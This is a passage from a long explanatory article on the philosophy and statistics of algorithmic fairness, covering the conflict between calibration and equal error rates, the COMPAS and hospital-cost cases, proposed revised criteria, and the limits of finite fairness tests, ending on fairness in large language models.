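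Fleisher therefore proposes that all these criteria are evidence of fairness or unfairness, and that none is a condition of fairness. Fingerprints on a murder weapon are evidence against a suspect, although a murderer may wear gloves and an innocent person may own the knife. Similarly, unequal false positive rates can give an auditor a reason to investigate, but the auditor may find an innocent explanation. This view also explains how two criteria can both be useful even though no system can satisfy both, since evidence often conflicts.

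A gap is stronger evidence of unfairness the more likely it is when a system is unfair than when it is fair. When the theorems make some gap certain either way, only an unusually large one reveals anything new about the score. Fleisher accepts this for a tool that helps borrowers judge whether they can repay a loan. He expects a fair tool of this kind to be calibrated, so he does not count its unequal false positive rates against it.

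He judges COMPAS differently. Because a false positive can mean unnecessary jail, he thinks the gap in error rates outweighs the evidence from calibration. He also takes the conflict between the two criteria as a sign that base rates differ, and attributes that difference to injustice. Hedden could agree about the injustice and still place it outside the algorithm. Fleisher doesn't separate the two, because he thinks a system's fairness always depends on the society in which it operates. So they disagree partly about whether to judge the score alone or together with the institutions around it.

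If violating a criterion is only evidence of unfairness, forcing a system to satisfy it may remove the evidence and leave the unfairness in place. For example, a developer could equalize false positive rates by raising white defendants' scores. Fleisher compares this to burying one's head in the sand to avoid bad news.

### What might error rates reveal?

*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) gives a reason to pay attention to error rates without requiring them to be equal. Equal predictive accuracy ensures that a score means the same thing for each group, so it concerns what to believe about a person, while fairness usually concerns how to act. An institution that acts on predictions has to decide how many false positives it will accept to avoid one false negative, and that number should not differ by race.

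In ProPublica's counts, COMPAS made about 1.5 false positives for every false negative among Black defendants, and about 0.76 among white defendants. It looks as if the system was more willing to risk wrongly flagging Black defendants. But base rates also affect the ratio. Take two groups of 2,000 people with base rates of 50 and 20 percent, where everyone has a calibrated score of 0.9 or 0.1 and a court flags the high scorers:

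| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People scoring 0.9 | 1,000 | 250 |
| False positives | 100 | 25 |
| People scoring 0.1 | 1,000 | 1,750 |
| False negatives | 100 | 175 |
| Ratio of false positives to false negatives | 1 | about 0.14 |

The court applies one standard to everyone, yet the ratios differ by a factor of seven. This is why Hellman treats an unequal ratio as a reason for suspicion, not as unfairness in itself. She adds that more accurate algorithms would reduce the unfairness, and that designers avoid some improvements because they wrongly assume that using race is always illegal.

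Robert Long goes further in *Fairness in Machine Learning: Against False Positive Rate Equality as a Measure of Fairness* (2020), questioning the assumption that calibration and equal false positive rates both capture something important. In one of his arguments, as Fleisher describes it, a designer can equalize the rates by making a score less accurate for the group that the criterion should protect. Members of that group would then face a greater risk of error and would have reason to complain. Long thinks fairness requires giving equal weight to the risk and harm of errors for each group. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he would set different cut-offs for groups that suffer differently from the same error.

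Loi and colleagues adapt an example from Long that shows how far apart the measures can be. A teacher grades papers by 303 Buddhist and 303 Muslim students, using only A and B. She gives As to 3 Buddhists and 300 Muslims, and Bs to everyone else. In both groups, two-thirds of the As and two-thirds of the Bs are correct, so a grade is equally reliable whoever received it. But of the students whose papers deserved an A, only 2 of 102 Buddhists got one, compared with 200 of 201 Muslims.

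The teacher grades 404 of the 606 papers correctly. She would have graded 402 correctly without reading them if she had given every Muslim an A and every Buddhist a B. Her grades meet the standard of equal predictive value, but they reflect little more than the students' religion, which is immediately clear from the error rates. The case is a good reason not to dismiss error rates as irrelevant, though it does not show that they must always be equal.

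### Accurate averages and fair chances

Eva's own proposal, base rate tracking, requires the difference between a group's average score and its base rate to be the same for every group. If the base rates are 50 and 20 percent, average scores of 0.55 and 0.25 pass the test because both are five points too high. Averages of 0.60 and 0.20 fail because they exaggerate the difference between the groups. Eva's idea is that a score should treat one group as riskier only to the extent that it is riskier.

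Every calibrated score passes this test, including the postcode score of the racist bank, so Eva offers it as a necessary but not sufficient condition. It can also miss mistakes about individuals, because errors within a group may cancel out. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, give an example with two people in each group, one of whom has the outcome. In the first group, the person with the outcome scores 3/4 and the person without it scores 2/3. In the second group, these scores are reversed. The group averages match, so the test is met, even though the person with the outcome in the second group has the lower score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also questions whether fairness always requires scores to reflect differences in risk. Airports screen everyone's bags although some passengers pose less risk than others, and many people regard this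 equal treatment as fair.

The philosopher Sune Holm starts from John Broome's principle that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. If five patients have equal claims to one kidney, which can't be divided, a lottery gives each of them an equal chance. Holm argues that the statistical criteria apply the same idea. If all defendants who would not reoffend have an equal claim to release, then equal false positive rates seem to give them equal chances of getting it. He thinks claims depend on real outcomes rather than predictions, which favours error rates over predictive values.

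Castro and Loi, in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, reply that a rate for a group is not a chance for an individual. Most algorithms always give the same answer for the same input. Suppose a court's algorithm wrongly flags 30 percent of the non-reoffenders in each racial group by flagging everyone from certain streets. Each non-reoffender's chance of being flagged is then either 100 percent or zero, depending on where they live, rather than 30 percent. Rates can also be equal between men and women and between Black and white people while Black women do worse than anyone else. The reply refutes the claim that equal rates guarantee equal chances. They leave open whether fairness might concern the chances of a typical member of each group, which equal rates do equalize.

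Loi and colleagues develop a principle of that kind, called fair equality of chances. Let U be the benefit or harm that a decision brings to a person, and let J be whatever justifies giving people different amounts of it, such as need or effort. The principle requires that, for any two socially important groups a and b and any value j:

E(U | A = a, J = j) = E(U | A = b, J = j)

Under this principle, equally deserving people must do equally well on average, whichever group they belong to. A lottery satisfies it but often gives the benefit to the wrong people, so the principle is a necessary condition, not a complete account of a good decision.

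Different choices of U and J turn it into different statistical criteria:

| What benefits or harms people (U) | What justifies a difference (J) | Resulting criterion |
|---|---|---|
| The decision | The actual outcome | Separation |
| The actual outcome | The decision | Sufficiency |

The example for separation is a city that gives cash to help children stay in school. The cash is the benefit, and the justification for receiving it is that the child would otherwise drop out. Race should therefore make no difference to the chance of getting the cash among children who would drop out, or among those who would not. Suppose 50 percent of Black pupils and 20 percent of white pupils would drop out, and in both groups the programme reaches 70 percent of those pupils and 30 percent of the rest. The programme satisfies separation, but 70 percent of the Black recipients would have dropped out without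 it, compared with 37 percent of the white recipients. Loi and his co-authors admit that this seems to favour white children, but answer that any choice between the criteria has some counterintuitive result.

Loi and his co-authors illustrate sufficiency with a company that lets amateurs drive racing cars and advises some of them not to. The benefit at stake is survival. They assume that drivers who were told it was safe to race have a full claim to survive, while those who ignored a warning have a weaker one. Drivers who received the same advice should then be equally likely to survive, whatever their group. They concede that they chose this moral theory to fit the criterion, and that real decisions may rarely require exact sufficiency or separation.

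Fleisher objects that the details can change the answer even within one kind of decision. If the city wants its programme to redress past wrongs to Black pupils, it may give them more of the cash, and he thinks this is fair even though it violates separation. Defenders of the principle could answer that past wrongs are now part of what justifies the benefit, so J has changed. Fleisher also suggests that giving cash to every pupil would be a counterexample, but that policy satisfies separation, since everyone has the same chance of getting the money. The principle therefore survives these cases, but only because it leaves the hardest question, what J is, to another theory. In a bail hearing, J might be what the defendant will do, which leads to separation, or the risk that the evidence supports, which leads to equal treatment of people with equal risk. ProPublica and Northpointe could both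 accept the principle and still disagree about J.

### Changing the criteria to keep both intuitions

Some philosophers have tried to revise the conflicting criteria so that a system can meet both. Beigang (2023), in *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, proposes applying them only to matched people, who belong to different groups but are alike in other relevant ways. For example, an auditor might compare Black and white defendants who have the same age, sex and criminal record. If the matching is perfect, the two matched groups have the same base rate, and the theorems no longer prevent a system from having both equal error rates and equal predictive values.

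Honenberger, Ola and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Matching on Evaluation of Accuracy, Fairness, and Fairness Impossibility*, tried this on the COMPAS data. In one version they paired Black and white defendants by sex, age, number of prior convictions and charge:

| Gap between Black and white defendants | All defendants | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 22 points | 8 points |
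| False negative rate | 20 points | 6 points |
| Positive predictive value | 5 points | 3 points |

Matching removed most of the gap in error rates, but it also changed who was being compared. About half of the matched defendants had no prior convictions, compared with 29 percent of all defendants, and some records appeared up to seven times. The smaller gaps therefore apply to a younger group with fewer convictions.

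Matching removes real differences between the groups from the comparison. If Black defendants have longer records because police watched them more closely, comparing people with equal records leaves that difference out. An algorithm that ignores race gives both members of a perfectly matched pair the same score, so it will pass unless the same features predict reoffending differently for the two races. Beigang considers an algorithm that makes more mistakes about one ethnic group only because it is biased against young people, who make up a larger share of that group. He regards it as fair to the ethnic group, while Loi and colleagues regard it as unfair because the group still bears more of the errors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some scholars object more fundamentally that race partly consists of things like exposure to policing, so nobody can match people on everything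 except race.

Nielsen and Stewart instead keep equal error rates and weaken calibration. Their replacement, Spanning, requires each group's base rate to lie between the lowest and highest scores in that group. If 25 percent of a group reoffend but everyone in it scores above 0.25, the score overstates the group's overall risk and violates Spanning. Unlike calibration and base rate tracking, Spanning is compatible with equal error rates even when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. It keeps one attractive feature of calibration, that only a perfect score can satisfy it for every possible group.

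Under Spanning, a score may no longer mean the same thing for everyone. We can treat the label in the school programme as a score of 1 for children who get cash and 0 for the rest. Both groups contain 1s and 0s, and both base rates lie between 0 and 1, so Spanning holds. But among pupils with a score of 1, the risk of dropping out is 70 percent for Black pupils and 37 percent for white pupils. Any yes-or-no rule satisfies Spanning if it selects some, but not all, members of every group. Nielsen and Stewart acknowledge that Spanning is weak and offer it only as one necessary condition alongside equal error rates. They assume that equal error rates are necessary, so their proposal gives people who accept Hedden's argument no reason to change their minds.

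### Three readings of an impossibility theorem

Some scholars think the theorems reveal a real dilemma because they regard both separation and sufficiency as requirements of fairness. Gabbrielle Johnson, whom Hedden quotes, concludes that "There is no such thing as an unbiased program." Supporting this view requires showing that fairness demands both criteria in the same case. Their plausibility is not enough, because in the coin case several plausible criteria are violated and nobody is wronged. The dilemma is most credible where errors do serious harm and the groups have a history of unequal treatment, as in decisions about jail.

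Others infer that at least one of the criteria is not a requirement of fairness. Hedden and Long reject equal error rates, whereas Nielsen and Stewart keep them and weaken calibration. The impossibility theorems are compatible with both choices, so each side has to rely on examples. Independence is the easiest criterion to reject as a general rule for predictions, since even a perfect predictor violates it when base rates differ. Fleisher denies that any of the criteria is a strict requirement.

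A third possibility is that the criteria suit different uses. A borrower who wants to know whether she can afford a loan needs a score that is as reliable for her group as for any other. A child who needs help to stay in school has an interest in being as likely to get it as a child of another race with the same need. If no single use calls for both criteria, the conflict in the theorem never has to arise in practice. COMPAS is hard to fit into this view, because a judge uses the same score to estimate a defendant's risk and to decide whether to jail them.

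## What if the unequal base rates are mistaken, unjust or changeable?

Separation and sufficiency conflict only where base rates differ, and the theorems take base rates as given. The records behind those rates may be wrong, the difference may be real but result from injustice, or people may behave differently once they know how a system will treat them.

### When the records mismeasure the outcome

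Suppose 40 percent of people in each of two groups reoffend, but police detect 90 percent of the reoffenders in Group 1 and only 60 percent in Group 2. A court's rule flags 70 percent of reoffenders and 30 percent of everyone else in both groups, and being flagged does not affect the chance of detection. Judged by what people really did, the rule satisfies independence, separation and sufficiency. An auditor who has only arrest records gets different figures:

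| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate, actual | 40% | 40% |
| Base rate, recorded | 36% | 24% |
| Positive predictive value, actual | 60.9% | 60.9% |
| Positive predictive value, recorded | 54.8% | 36.5% |
| False positive rate, actual | 30% | 30% |
| False positive rate, recorded | 32.5% | 38.4% |

The auditor would conclude that the rule is too harsh on Group 2. If the court responded by raising Group 1's scores, it would further burden the group that police already watch more closely. Here the conflict comes entirely from the records, and accurate records would remove it.

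But better measurement does not always narrow the gap between groups. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, is the main study of the hospital models that used the cost of care to measure medical need. It covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital. The model did not use race. Patients with scores in the top 3 percent qualified automatically for a programme of extra care.

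| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average yearly cost in the top 5 percent of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions at the cut-off for automatic entry | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The score came close to satisfying sufficiency as a prediction of cost, but not of health. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than care for white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors may all contribute to this gap.

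To estimate the effect on patients, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. They also trained new models on different targets. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, 21 percent when it predicted the cost of emergencies and hospital stays, and 26.7 percent when it predicted chronic conditions. The simulated swap had a larger effect partly because it used patients' actual health, which can't be observed in advance. The 26.7 percent is therefore a better guide to what a hospital could achieve by changing the target.

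Doctors could also enrol patients with lower scores, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who joined the programme, compared with 18.3 percent if the hospital had chosen at random among people with similar scores. Their share would have been 26.9 percent if the hospital had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. Chicago Booth reports that a new target combining cost and health reduced the bias by 86 percent on one measure.

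The new target made the programme fairer, but it did not make the groups' base rates more equal. On average, Black patients' care cost 12 percent more than white patients', but Black patients had 58 percent more chronic conditions. About 44 percent of Black patients and 29 percent of white patients had high blood pressure, so an imperfect prediction of that condition could not satisfy both separation and sufficiency. Correcting the records removes this conflict only if the corrected base rates are equal.

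### Two assumptions about data

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, examine what a designer has to assume about records before choosing a fairness method. Like Jacobs and Wallach, they distinguish qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as a college applicant's ability, from the records that stand in for them, such as test scores. A decision rule f is fair, in their sense, if people with similar qualities get similar decisions. If d is the distance between two people's qualities, D is the distance between their decisions, and ε and ε′ are small tolerances, the rule must meet this condition for any two people x and y:

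if d(x, y) ≤ ε, then D(f(x), f(y)) ≤ ε′

One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that records accurately show how similar or different people are. A college that accepts this assumption can be fair by making similar decisions about applicants with similar records. The assumption supports individual fairness and counts against adjusting decisions by group, because an adjustment would treat equally able applicants differently.

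The other assumption, "we're all equal", is that the groups have almost the same distribution of the relevant qualities, whatever the records show. A college that accepts it should treat a gap in average test scores as an error in the test and admit the same share of each group. The assumption therefore favours independence. Friedler and colleagues prove that each method works under its own assumption and show by counterexample that it can fail under the other.

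Suppose one group scores 50 points lower on average on an admissions test. Under "what you see is what you get", applicants with 550 points from either group are equally able. Under "we're all equal", an applicant with 550 points from the lower-scoring group is as able as one with 600 from the other. The gap may also have both causes. If 30 points come from a biased test and 20 from a real difference in preparation, using the raw scores underrates applicants from the lower-scoring group by 30 points, and adding 50 points to their scores to equalize the distributions overrates them by 20.

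Separation and sufficiency both compare decisions with recorded outcomes, so anyone who uses them needs to trust those outcomes. Friedler and colleagues do not discuss either criterion, but Green notes that some scholars call such criteria "bias preserving" because a perfect predictor always satisfies them, even if the outcomes it predicts result from discrimination.

Evidence can sometimes test the assumptions. Obermeyer and colleagues used diagnoses and laboratory results as well as costs to show that neither assumption held at the hospital, since spending was a poor guide to need and Black patients were sicker. But "we're all equal" can also be read as a moral claim, which such evidence cannot refute. On this view, groups may differ in preparation or ability at the time of the decision, but a college should disregard differences caused by circumstances that applicants did not control,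 such as the quality of their schools.

### Real differences that result from injustice

Accurate records can also reflect unfair treatment by people other than the decision-maker. *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) describes how employers who discriminate against disabled people can make it harder for them to repay loans. Among applicants who would repay, a lender could approve equal shares of disabled and non-disabled people, which would meet part of separation. This would not help the disabled people who would have repaid if an employer had hired them.

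Green bases a broader criticism on this. He calls the usual approach "formal algorithmic fairness" because it examines a single decision in isolation from what happens before and after it. He illustrates what this leaves out with a perfect risk score, which would satisfy both separation and sufficiency. With ProPublica's base rates, a court that jailed everyone the score flagged would still jail 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants. Green attributes the difference in reoffending to past and present discrimination, so in his view the court would be punishing Black communities for conditions that others imposed on them.

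His alternative, "substantive algorithmic fairness", draws on Elizabeth Anderson and the legal scholars Martha Minow and Joseph Fishkin. He recommends reducing both the inequalities that lead up to a decision (the relational response) and the harm that follows from an unfavourable one (the structural response).

| | College admissions | Release before trial |
|---|---|---|
| Relational response | Distribute school resources more equally | Reduce crime through better education, welfare and housing |
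| Structural response | Create more ways to live well without a degree | Detain fewer people and offer support to those at high risk |

Green thinks officials should first diagnose the inequality, then choose reforms, and only then ask whether an algorithm could help. Some states, for example, use algorithms to clear old criminal records. He accepts the ordinary statistical methods if the data do not reflect a social hierarchy and the decision does not make one worse.

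A relational reform that made reoffending equally common among Black and white defendants would remove the conflict. A structural reform leaves the base rates and the conflict unchanged but makes errors less harmful. In Chouldechova's sentencing example, if a high-risk label added one month instead of 12, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about six extra days on average, instead of 2.6 extra months, because of the same gap in false positive rates.

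Judges must decide cases before schools can be improved, and Green's approach does not determine which errors they should risk. Lowering the stakes of those decisions takes less time than improving schools. Green cites places that stopped seeking to detain people arrested for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies and saw no increase in reoffending. People who reject his explanation of the racial difference could still support such a change, since unnecessary detention harms defendants of every race.

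### Matching the statistics of a just society

Political philosophers distinguish ideal theory, which describes a just society, from nonideal theory, which starts from the injustices of an existing one. According to Sahlgren's *When the Ideal Does Not Compute*, critics say that fair machine learning, like ideal theories of justice, gives poor guidance where injustice is widespread. In their account, a designer imagines a society in which some statistic is equal between groups, measures how far the real figures depart from it, and adjusts the system until the gap closes. This may do nothing about the injustice that caused the gap, and may make matters worse.

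The hospital programme is a good test of this warning. In a just society, Black and white patients might be equally healthy, and a good programme would then select the same share of each group. But at this hospital, Black patients were sicker than white patients. They made up about 12 percent of the sample and 17.7 percent of the patients whom the biased model selected automatically. Equal selection rates would have reduced the second figure to about 12 percent and taken care away from people who needed it.

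We also can't tell from the size of a gap who should fix it. A company may hire few people from a poor district because its interviewers are prejudiced or because the district's schools are bad. The company can retrain its interviewers, but the schools are mainly the government's responsibility. Hiring equal shares from each district might correct for the prejudice, but it would not improve the schools.

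Sina Fazelpour, Zachary Lipton and David Danks argue in *Algorithmic fairness and the situated dynamics of justice* that the field pays too much attention to target states and too little to what happens after someone deploys a system. They propose judging the whole trajectory over time, including how robust it is. Suppose two lending policies would both produce equal approval rates in ten years, but one lends gradually to people who can repay, while the other burdens a generation of borrowers with bad debts. The second does serious harm that the final approval rates don't show. A policy whose gains disappear in the next recession is also worse than one whose gains last.

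### Can base rates become equal?

Sahlgren (2024), in *What's Impossible about Algorithmic Fairness?*, argues with cautious optimism that separation and sufficiency could one day both hold. He borrows a distinction from political philosophy between hard constraints, such as the laws of logic, which nobody can remove, and soft constraints, such as institutions and habits, which people can change. The theorem is a hard constraint, but the unequal base rates that make it apply are not. A fair system that is infeasible now may therefore become feasible if people work together to remove the inequalities that affect a particular decision. Sahlgren also recommends building models for local populations rather than one model for everyone, because base rates are more likely to be nearly equal within a small population.

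In their reply, Erman, Furendal and Möller (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Feasibility*, agree that feasibility matters but think it settles less than Sahlgren suggests. People can meet almost any ideal, they point out, if they apply it to a small enough area. Consider two towns with the following defendants:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Reoffending rate, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | 800 | 200 | 50% |
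| Town B | 200 | 800 | 20% |

The two groups have equal base rates within each town, so each court can use a rule that satisfies every criterion. Suppose both courts flag 70 percent of reoffenders and 30 percent of everyone else. If a regional auditor combines the towns' data, 65 percent of flagged people in Group 1 reoffend, and 45 percent in Group 2. The conflict reappears because Group 1 lives mostly in the town with more crime, and that may be the inequality that needs attention.

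Erman and colleagues also object that "later" could mean next year or the distant future. Officials may have to accept less fairness now for more later, or less fairness in one decision for a fairer society, and facts about feasibility cannot determine how much fairness to give up. Even where equal base rates cannot be achieved, a predictive model may still be more just than the alternatives. They also warn against lowering moral standards to fit what seems achievable, since people once thought it infeasible to abolish slavery or give women the vote.

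Sahlgren responded in a short article, *On Feasibility and Algorithmic Fairness* (2025). One point in favour of his original view is that reform can ease the conflict long before base rates are exactly equal. By Smola and Smola's result, halving the gap in base rates also halves the smallest possible gap in a calibrated score's averages, if the score's accuracy stays the same. But which gaps to accept in the meantime is a moral question, as Erman and colleagues maintain.

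### When people respond to the system

A system can also change base rates by changing how people behave. If honest tax returns are less likely to lead to an audit, taxpayers have more reason to be honest. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, use such responses to design a system that has equal error rates and equal predictive values even though its predictions are imperfect.

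In their model, people choose whether to comply with a rule, and complying costs each of them an amount c, which varies from person to person. An imperfect score then leads to a favourable or unfavourable decision. Let T be the chance of a favourable decision for someone who complies, F the chance for someone who does not, and r the value of a favourable decision, which Penn and Patty call the stakes. Complying raises a person's expected benefit by r × (T − F), so people comply when:

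c ≤ r × (T − F)

The base rate of compliance is the share of a group whose costs are below this threshold, and an institution can raise it by raising r. The mechanism has two stages:

1. **Equalize the error rates.** Suppose 80 percent of compliers and 20 percent of non-compliers in Group X score above a cut-off. In Group Y, where the score is less informative, the figures are 70 and 40 percent. The institution approves everyone above the cut-off in Group Y and nobody below it. In Group X, it approves a random 80 percent of people above the cut-off and 30 percent of those below. In both groups, T is then 70 percent and F is 40 percent.
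2. **Equalize compliance.** Suppose costs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 in Group X and on 1 in Group Y. People with negative costs would comply without any incentive. If approval is worth 3.33 to everyone, people with costs up to 1 comply, which is 84 percent of Group X but only 50 percent of Group Y. The institution therefore doubles the value of approval for Group Y to 6.67, which raises the threshold there to 2 and compliance to 84 percent.

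| | Group X | Group Y, same stakes | Group Y, doubled stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of approval | 3.33 | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| Share who comply | 84% | 50% | 84% |
| Approved if they comply | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Approved if they do not comply | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Approved people who complied | 90% | 64% | 90% |

With doubled stakes, the groups have the same base rate, error rates and predictive value. This is consistent with the theorems, because equal base rates are one of their exceptions.

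The drawback is that the same decision has different consequences for different groups, since approval is worth twice as much to a member of Group Y. Someone in Group Y with a cost of 1.5 will comply, but someone in Group X with the same cost will not, because approval is worth too little to them. The first stage also has a drawback, because it discards useful information about Group X, where the chance of approval for people who comply falls from 80 to 70 percent.

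Equalizing the base rates does not always require unequal stakes. Suppose costs in Group X are still centred on 0 but have a standard deviation of 2. If approval is worth 6.67 to everyone, 84 percent of each group complies, and the institution can treat the groups alike. Penn and Patty prove that this works without discouraging compliance whenever equal shares of the two groups would comply at some threshold of zero or more. If the only such threshold is negative, equal stakes require a system that penalizes compliance. In one of their examples, compliance then falls to 16 percent in both groups. If one group's costs are higher throughout the distribution, as in the table, only unequal stakes can equalize the base rates.

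Some institutions already vary consequences in this way. Courts in some countries scale fines to income, and many benefits are means-tested. These policies are easier to defend than race-based stakes, because income affects how much a fine hurts. In the United States, a larger reward or smaller penalty for one race would raise an obvious disparate treatment problem. Penn and Patty leave open whether unequal stakes are ever the right remedy.

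The mechanism also works only if people know how the system will treat them and can change their behaviour in response. Penn and Patty think it suits tax compliance, regulation and eligibility for benefits, but not past crimes or medical diagnoses, so it could not have helped the hospital. An institution would also need to know how costs vary within each group, although it cannot observe any individual's cost.

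Another way to equalize compliance is to change the costs. If simpler forms or free advice lowered every cost in Group Y by 1, 84 percent of both groups would comply when approval was worth 3.33 to everyone. This would be a relational reform in Green's sense and would remove the conflict between equal error rates and equal predictive values without giving the same decision different consequences for the two groups. Penn and Patty expect costs to be harder to change than stakes. But equal costs would remove the reason for unequal treatment, whereas unequal stakes only move it from the errors to the consequences.

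## Can any fixed list of tests show that a system is unbiased?

When two groups have equal base rates, a system can satisfy independence, separation and sufficiency together and still fail some other test that nobody has run. Smola and Smola proved that no finite list of criteria rules this out, unless the data can take only a limited number of values. They call the result the Pokémon theorem, after the slogan "gotta catch 'em all", because a finite list always misses some criterion.

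### How a difference escapes the list

Many fairness criteria compare an average between two groups. Let X be a person's recorded features and c a test, meaning any rule that turns those features into a number. The criterion holds when the average of c(X) is the same in both groups:

E[c(X) | A = 1] = E[c(X) | A = 2]

For independence, c is 1 for people the system selects and 0 for everyone else, so the two averages are selection rates.

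Suppose an employer records only whether applicants have a degree and whether they have experience:

| Applicant has | Group 1 | Group 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree and experience | 50% | 0% | +0.5 |
| Degree only | 0% | 50% | −0.5 |
| Experience only | 0% | 50% | −0.5 |
| Neither | 50% | 0% | +0.5 |

Half of each group has a degree and half of each group has experience, so comparing the groups on either qualification alone shows no difference. But no applicant in Group 1 has the same record as any applicant in Group 2. An employer who requires both qualifications will hire half of Group 1 and nobody from Group 2.

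The proof treats the last column, the difference between the groups, as a vector. Applying a test means multiplying each number in the column by the value the test gives to that kind of applicant, then adding the results. The degree test gives 1 to the first two rows and 0 to the others, so the total is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The test is at a right angle to the difference and cannot detect it. Smola and Smola then use the difference itself as the next test, which multiplies each number by itself and gives a total of 4 × 0.25 = 1. Whenever the groups differ at all, this sum of squares is above zero and the system fails the extra test.

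In the example, one more test is enough, because if the groups also had the same share of applicants with both qualifications, all four rows would have to match. In general, data that can take d values need d − 1 tests. Three yes-or-no features give eight kinds of applicant and so need seven tests, and six of them can miss a difference. Suppose the third feature is a driving licence. Group 1 is divided equally among the four kinds of applicant with none or two of the features, and Group 2 among the four kinds with one or three. The groups match on every single feature and every pair, but 25 percent of Group 2 has all three features and nobody in Group 1 does. Twenty yes-or-no features would need more than a million tests. If a feature such as income can take infinitely many values, then for any finite list of tests there are two groups that pass them all and still differ.

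Longer lists do help. Smola and Smola rank the directions in which people's data vary, from the most variable to the least, and write λⱼ for the variance in direction j. If the groups match in the first m directions, the largest difference that any further test of a standard size can find is at most 2√λₘ₊₁. If the variance falls as 1/j², this limit falls as 1/(m + 1), so increasing the list from 9 tests to 19 halves it. The limit stays above zero as long as the data vary in any untested direction.

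It took 2 such tests to eliminate 90 percent of the squared difference between Black and white defendants in the COMPAS data, 12 for men and women in US census data, and 30 for white and non-white Californians. An auditor would be unlikely to think of these tests, because each one uses all the features at once. Even after Smola and Smola matched the groups exactly on the average of every feature, a more sensitive test could still tell them apart in all three datasets. By contrast, a single test built from the observed difference left little difference distinguishable from noise. An auditor may therefore learn more by searching the data for the largest difference than by working through a fixed list of tests.

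### From different data to unfair treatment

Smola and Smola conclude that passing a finite list of tests does not make an algorithm fair, and that unfairness "originates in the data, not in the algorithm". The theorem shows only that the groups' data may differ in a way the tests missed. A finding of unfairness also requires that the missed difference affects a decision when it should not.

Neither addition is always true. In the example, an employer who requires only a degree will hire half of each group, so the hidden difference will not affect hiring rates. If the employer requires both qualifications, the same data produce a very unequal result, so the result depends on the rule as well as the data. Even when a difference affects decisions, it may be harmless. In Hedden's coin case, people in two rooms had coins with different biases, and nobody was wronged. Smola and Smola accept in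 an appendix that whether a difference matters depends on the application.

Identical data for two groups would not guarantee fairness either. A court that jailed defendants by lottery would pass every comparison between groups with the same records, but the defendants would still have good reason to complain. The records might also match only because someone mismeasured one of the groups.

The theorem is therefore strongest against a general certificate, such as a claim that a system is unbiased because it passed ten tests, but it does not rule out a narrower one. A city might show that fairness in its school programme requires only that the same share of eligible children in each group get help. If so, comparing those shares with enough data will settle whether the programme meets that requirement. Justifying the choice of that comparison on moral grounds is more difficult.

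### Groups within groups

Auditors also have to choose which groups to compare. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give an example in which race and sex are independent and each divides the population in half. A system approves Black men and white women and nobody else:

| Approved | Men | Women | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
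| Everyone | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The system satisfies independence for race and for sex, even though it rejects every Black woman and every white man. If half of each of the four subgroups deserved approval, its error rates would also be equal across races and between sexes. Kearns and colleagues found similar but less extreme failures when they applied standard machine learning methods to real data.

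Comparing every possible subgroup doesn't work, because any imperfect system is unfair to the subgroup made up of everyone it got wrong. An auditor who can define groups after seeing the results will therefore always find unfairness. Kearns and colleagues instead fix a large family of subgroups in advance, such as all combinations of the protected traits. They multiply each subgroup's share of the population by the gap between its approval rate and the overall rate, and require the result to be below a limit. In the example, Black women are a quarter of the population and their rate is 50 percentage points below average, which gives 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. This weighting keeps chance results in tiny groups from dominating the audit but, like the weights in Elzayn and Goldin's equation, it can hide serious harm to a small group.

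The number of subgroups grows quickly with the number of traits, and 18 yes-or-no traits can combine in 262,144 ways. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding a badly treated subgroup is as hard as a learning problem that no fast method is expected to solve in every case. Ordinary methods often work anyway. Using data on crime in US communities, the researchers trained models that still made useful predictions while keeping false positive rates roughly equal across every group that a weighted sum of 18 protected attributes could define.

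Small subgroups can lead to unequal performance even when the data contain no errors. Than (2026) proved in *No-Free-Fairness* that no learning method can guarantee equal performance from a limited sample, even when a perfectly fair and accurate rule exists, because rare groups supply too few examples. This worst-case result does not show how large the gaps will be in any particular system.

### Systems with no single task

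All these tests depend on knowing a system's task and the population it serves. But the same large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, may screen job applications, edit a personal letter and explain a tax form to people in any country, and many of these tasks have no recorded outcome to check against. In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) examined the field's main approaches to fairness and argued that none can make a general-purpose model fair.

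One approach is to keep protected traits out of the data. A bank can delete a column headed "sex", but a language model learns from ordinary prose, where such traits are harder to remove. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Alice had an easy time on a trip to South America because she grew up in Portugal. If a developer removes her country, the sentence no longer makes sense, and readers lose the hint that she went to Brazil, where people speak Portuguese. Models can also infer an author's age, sex and location from their writing.

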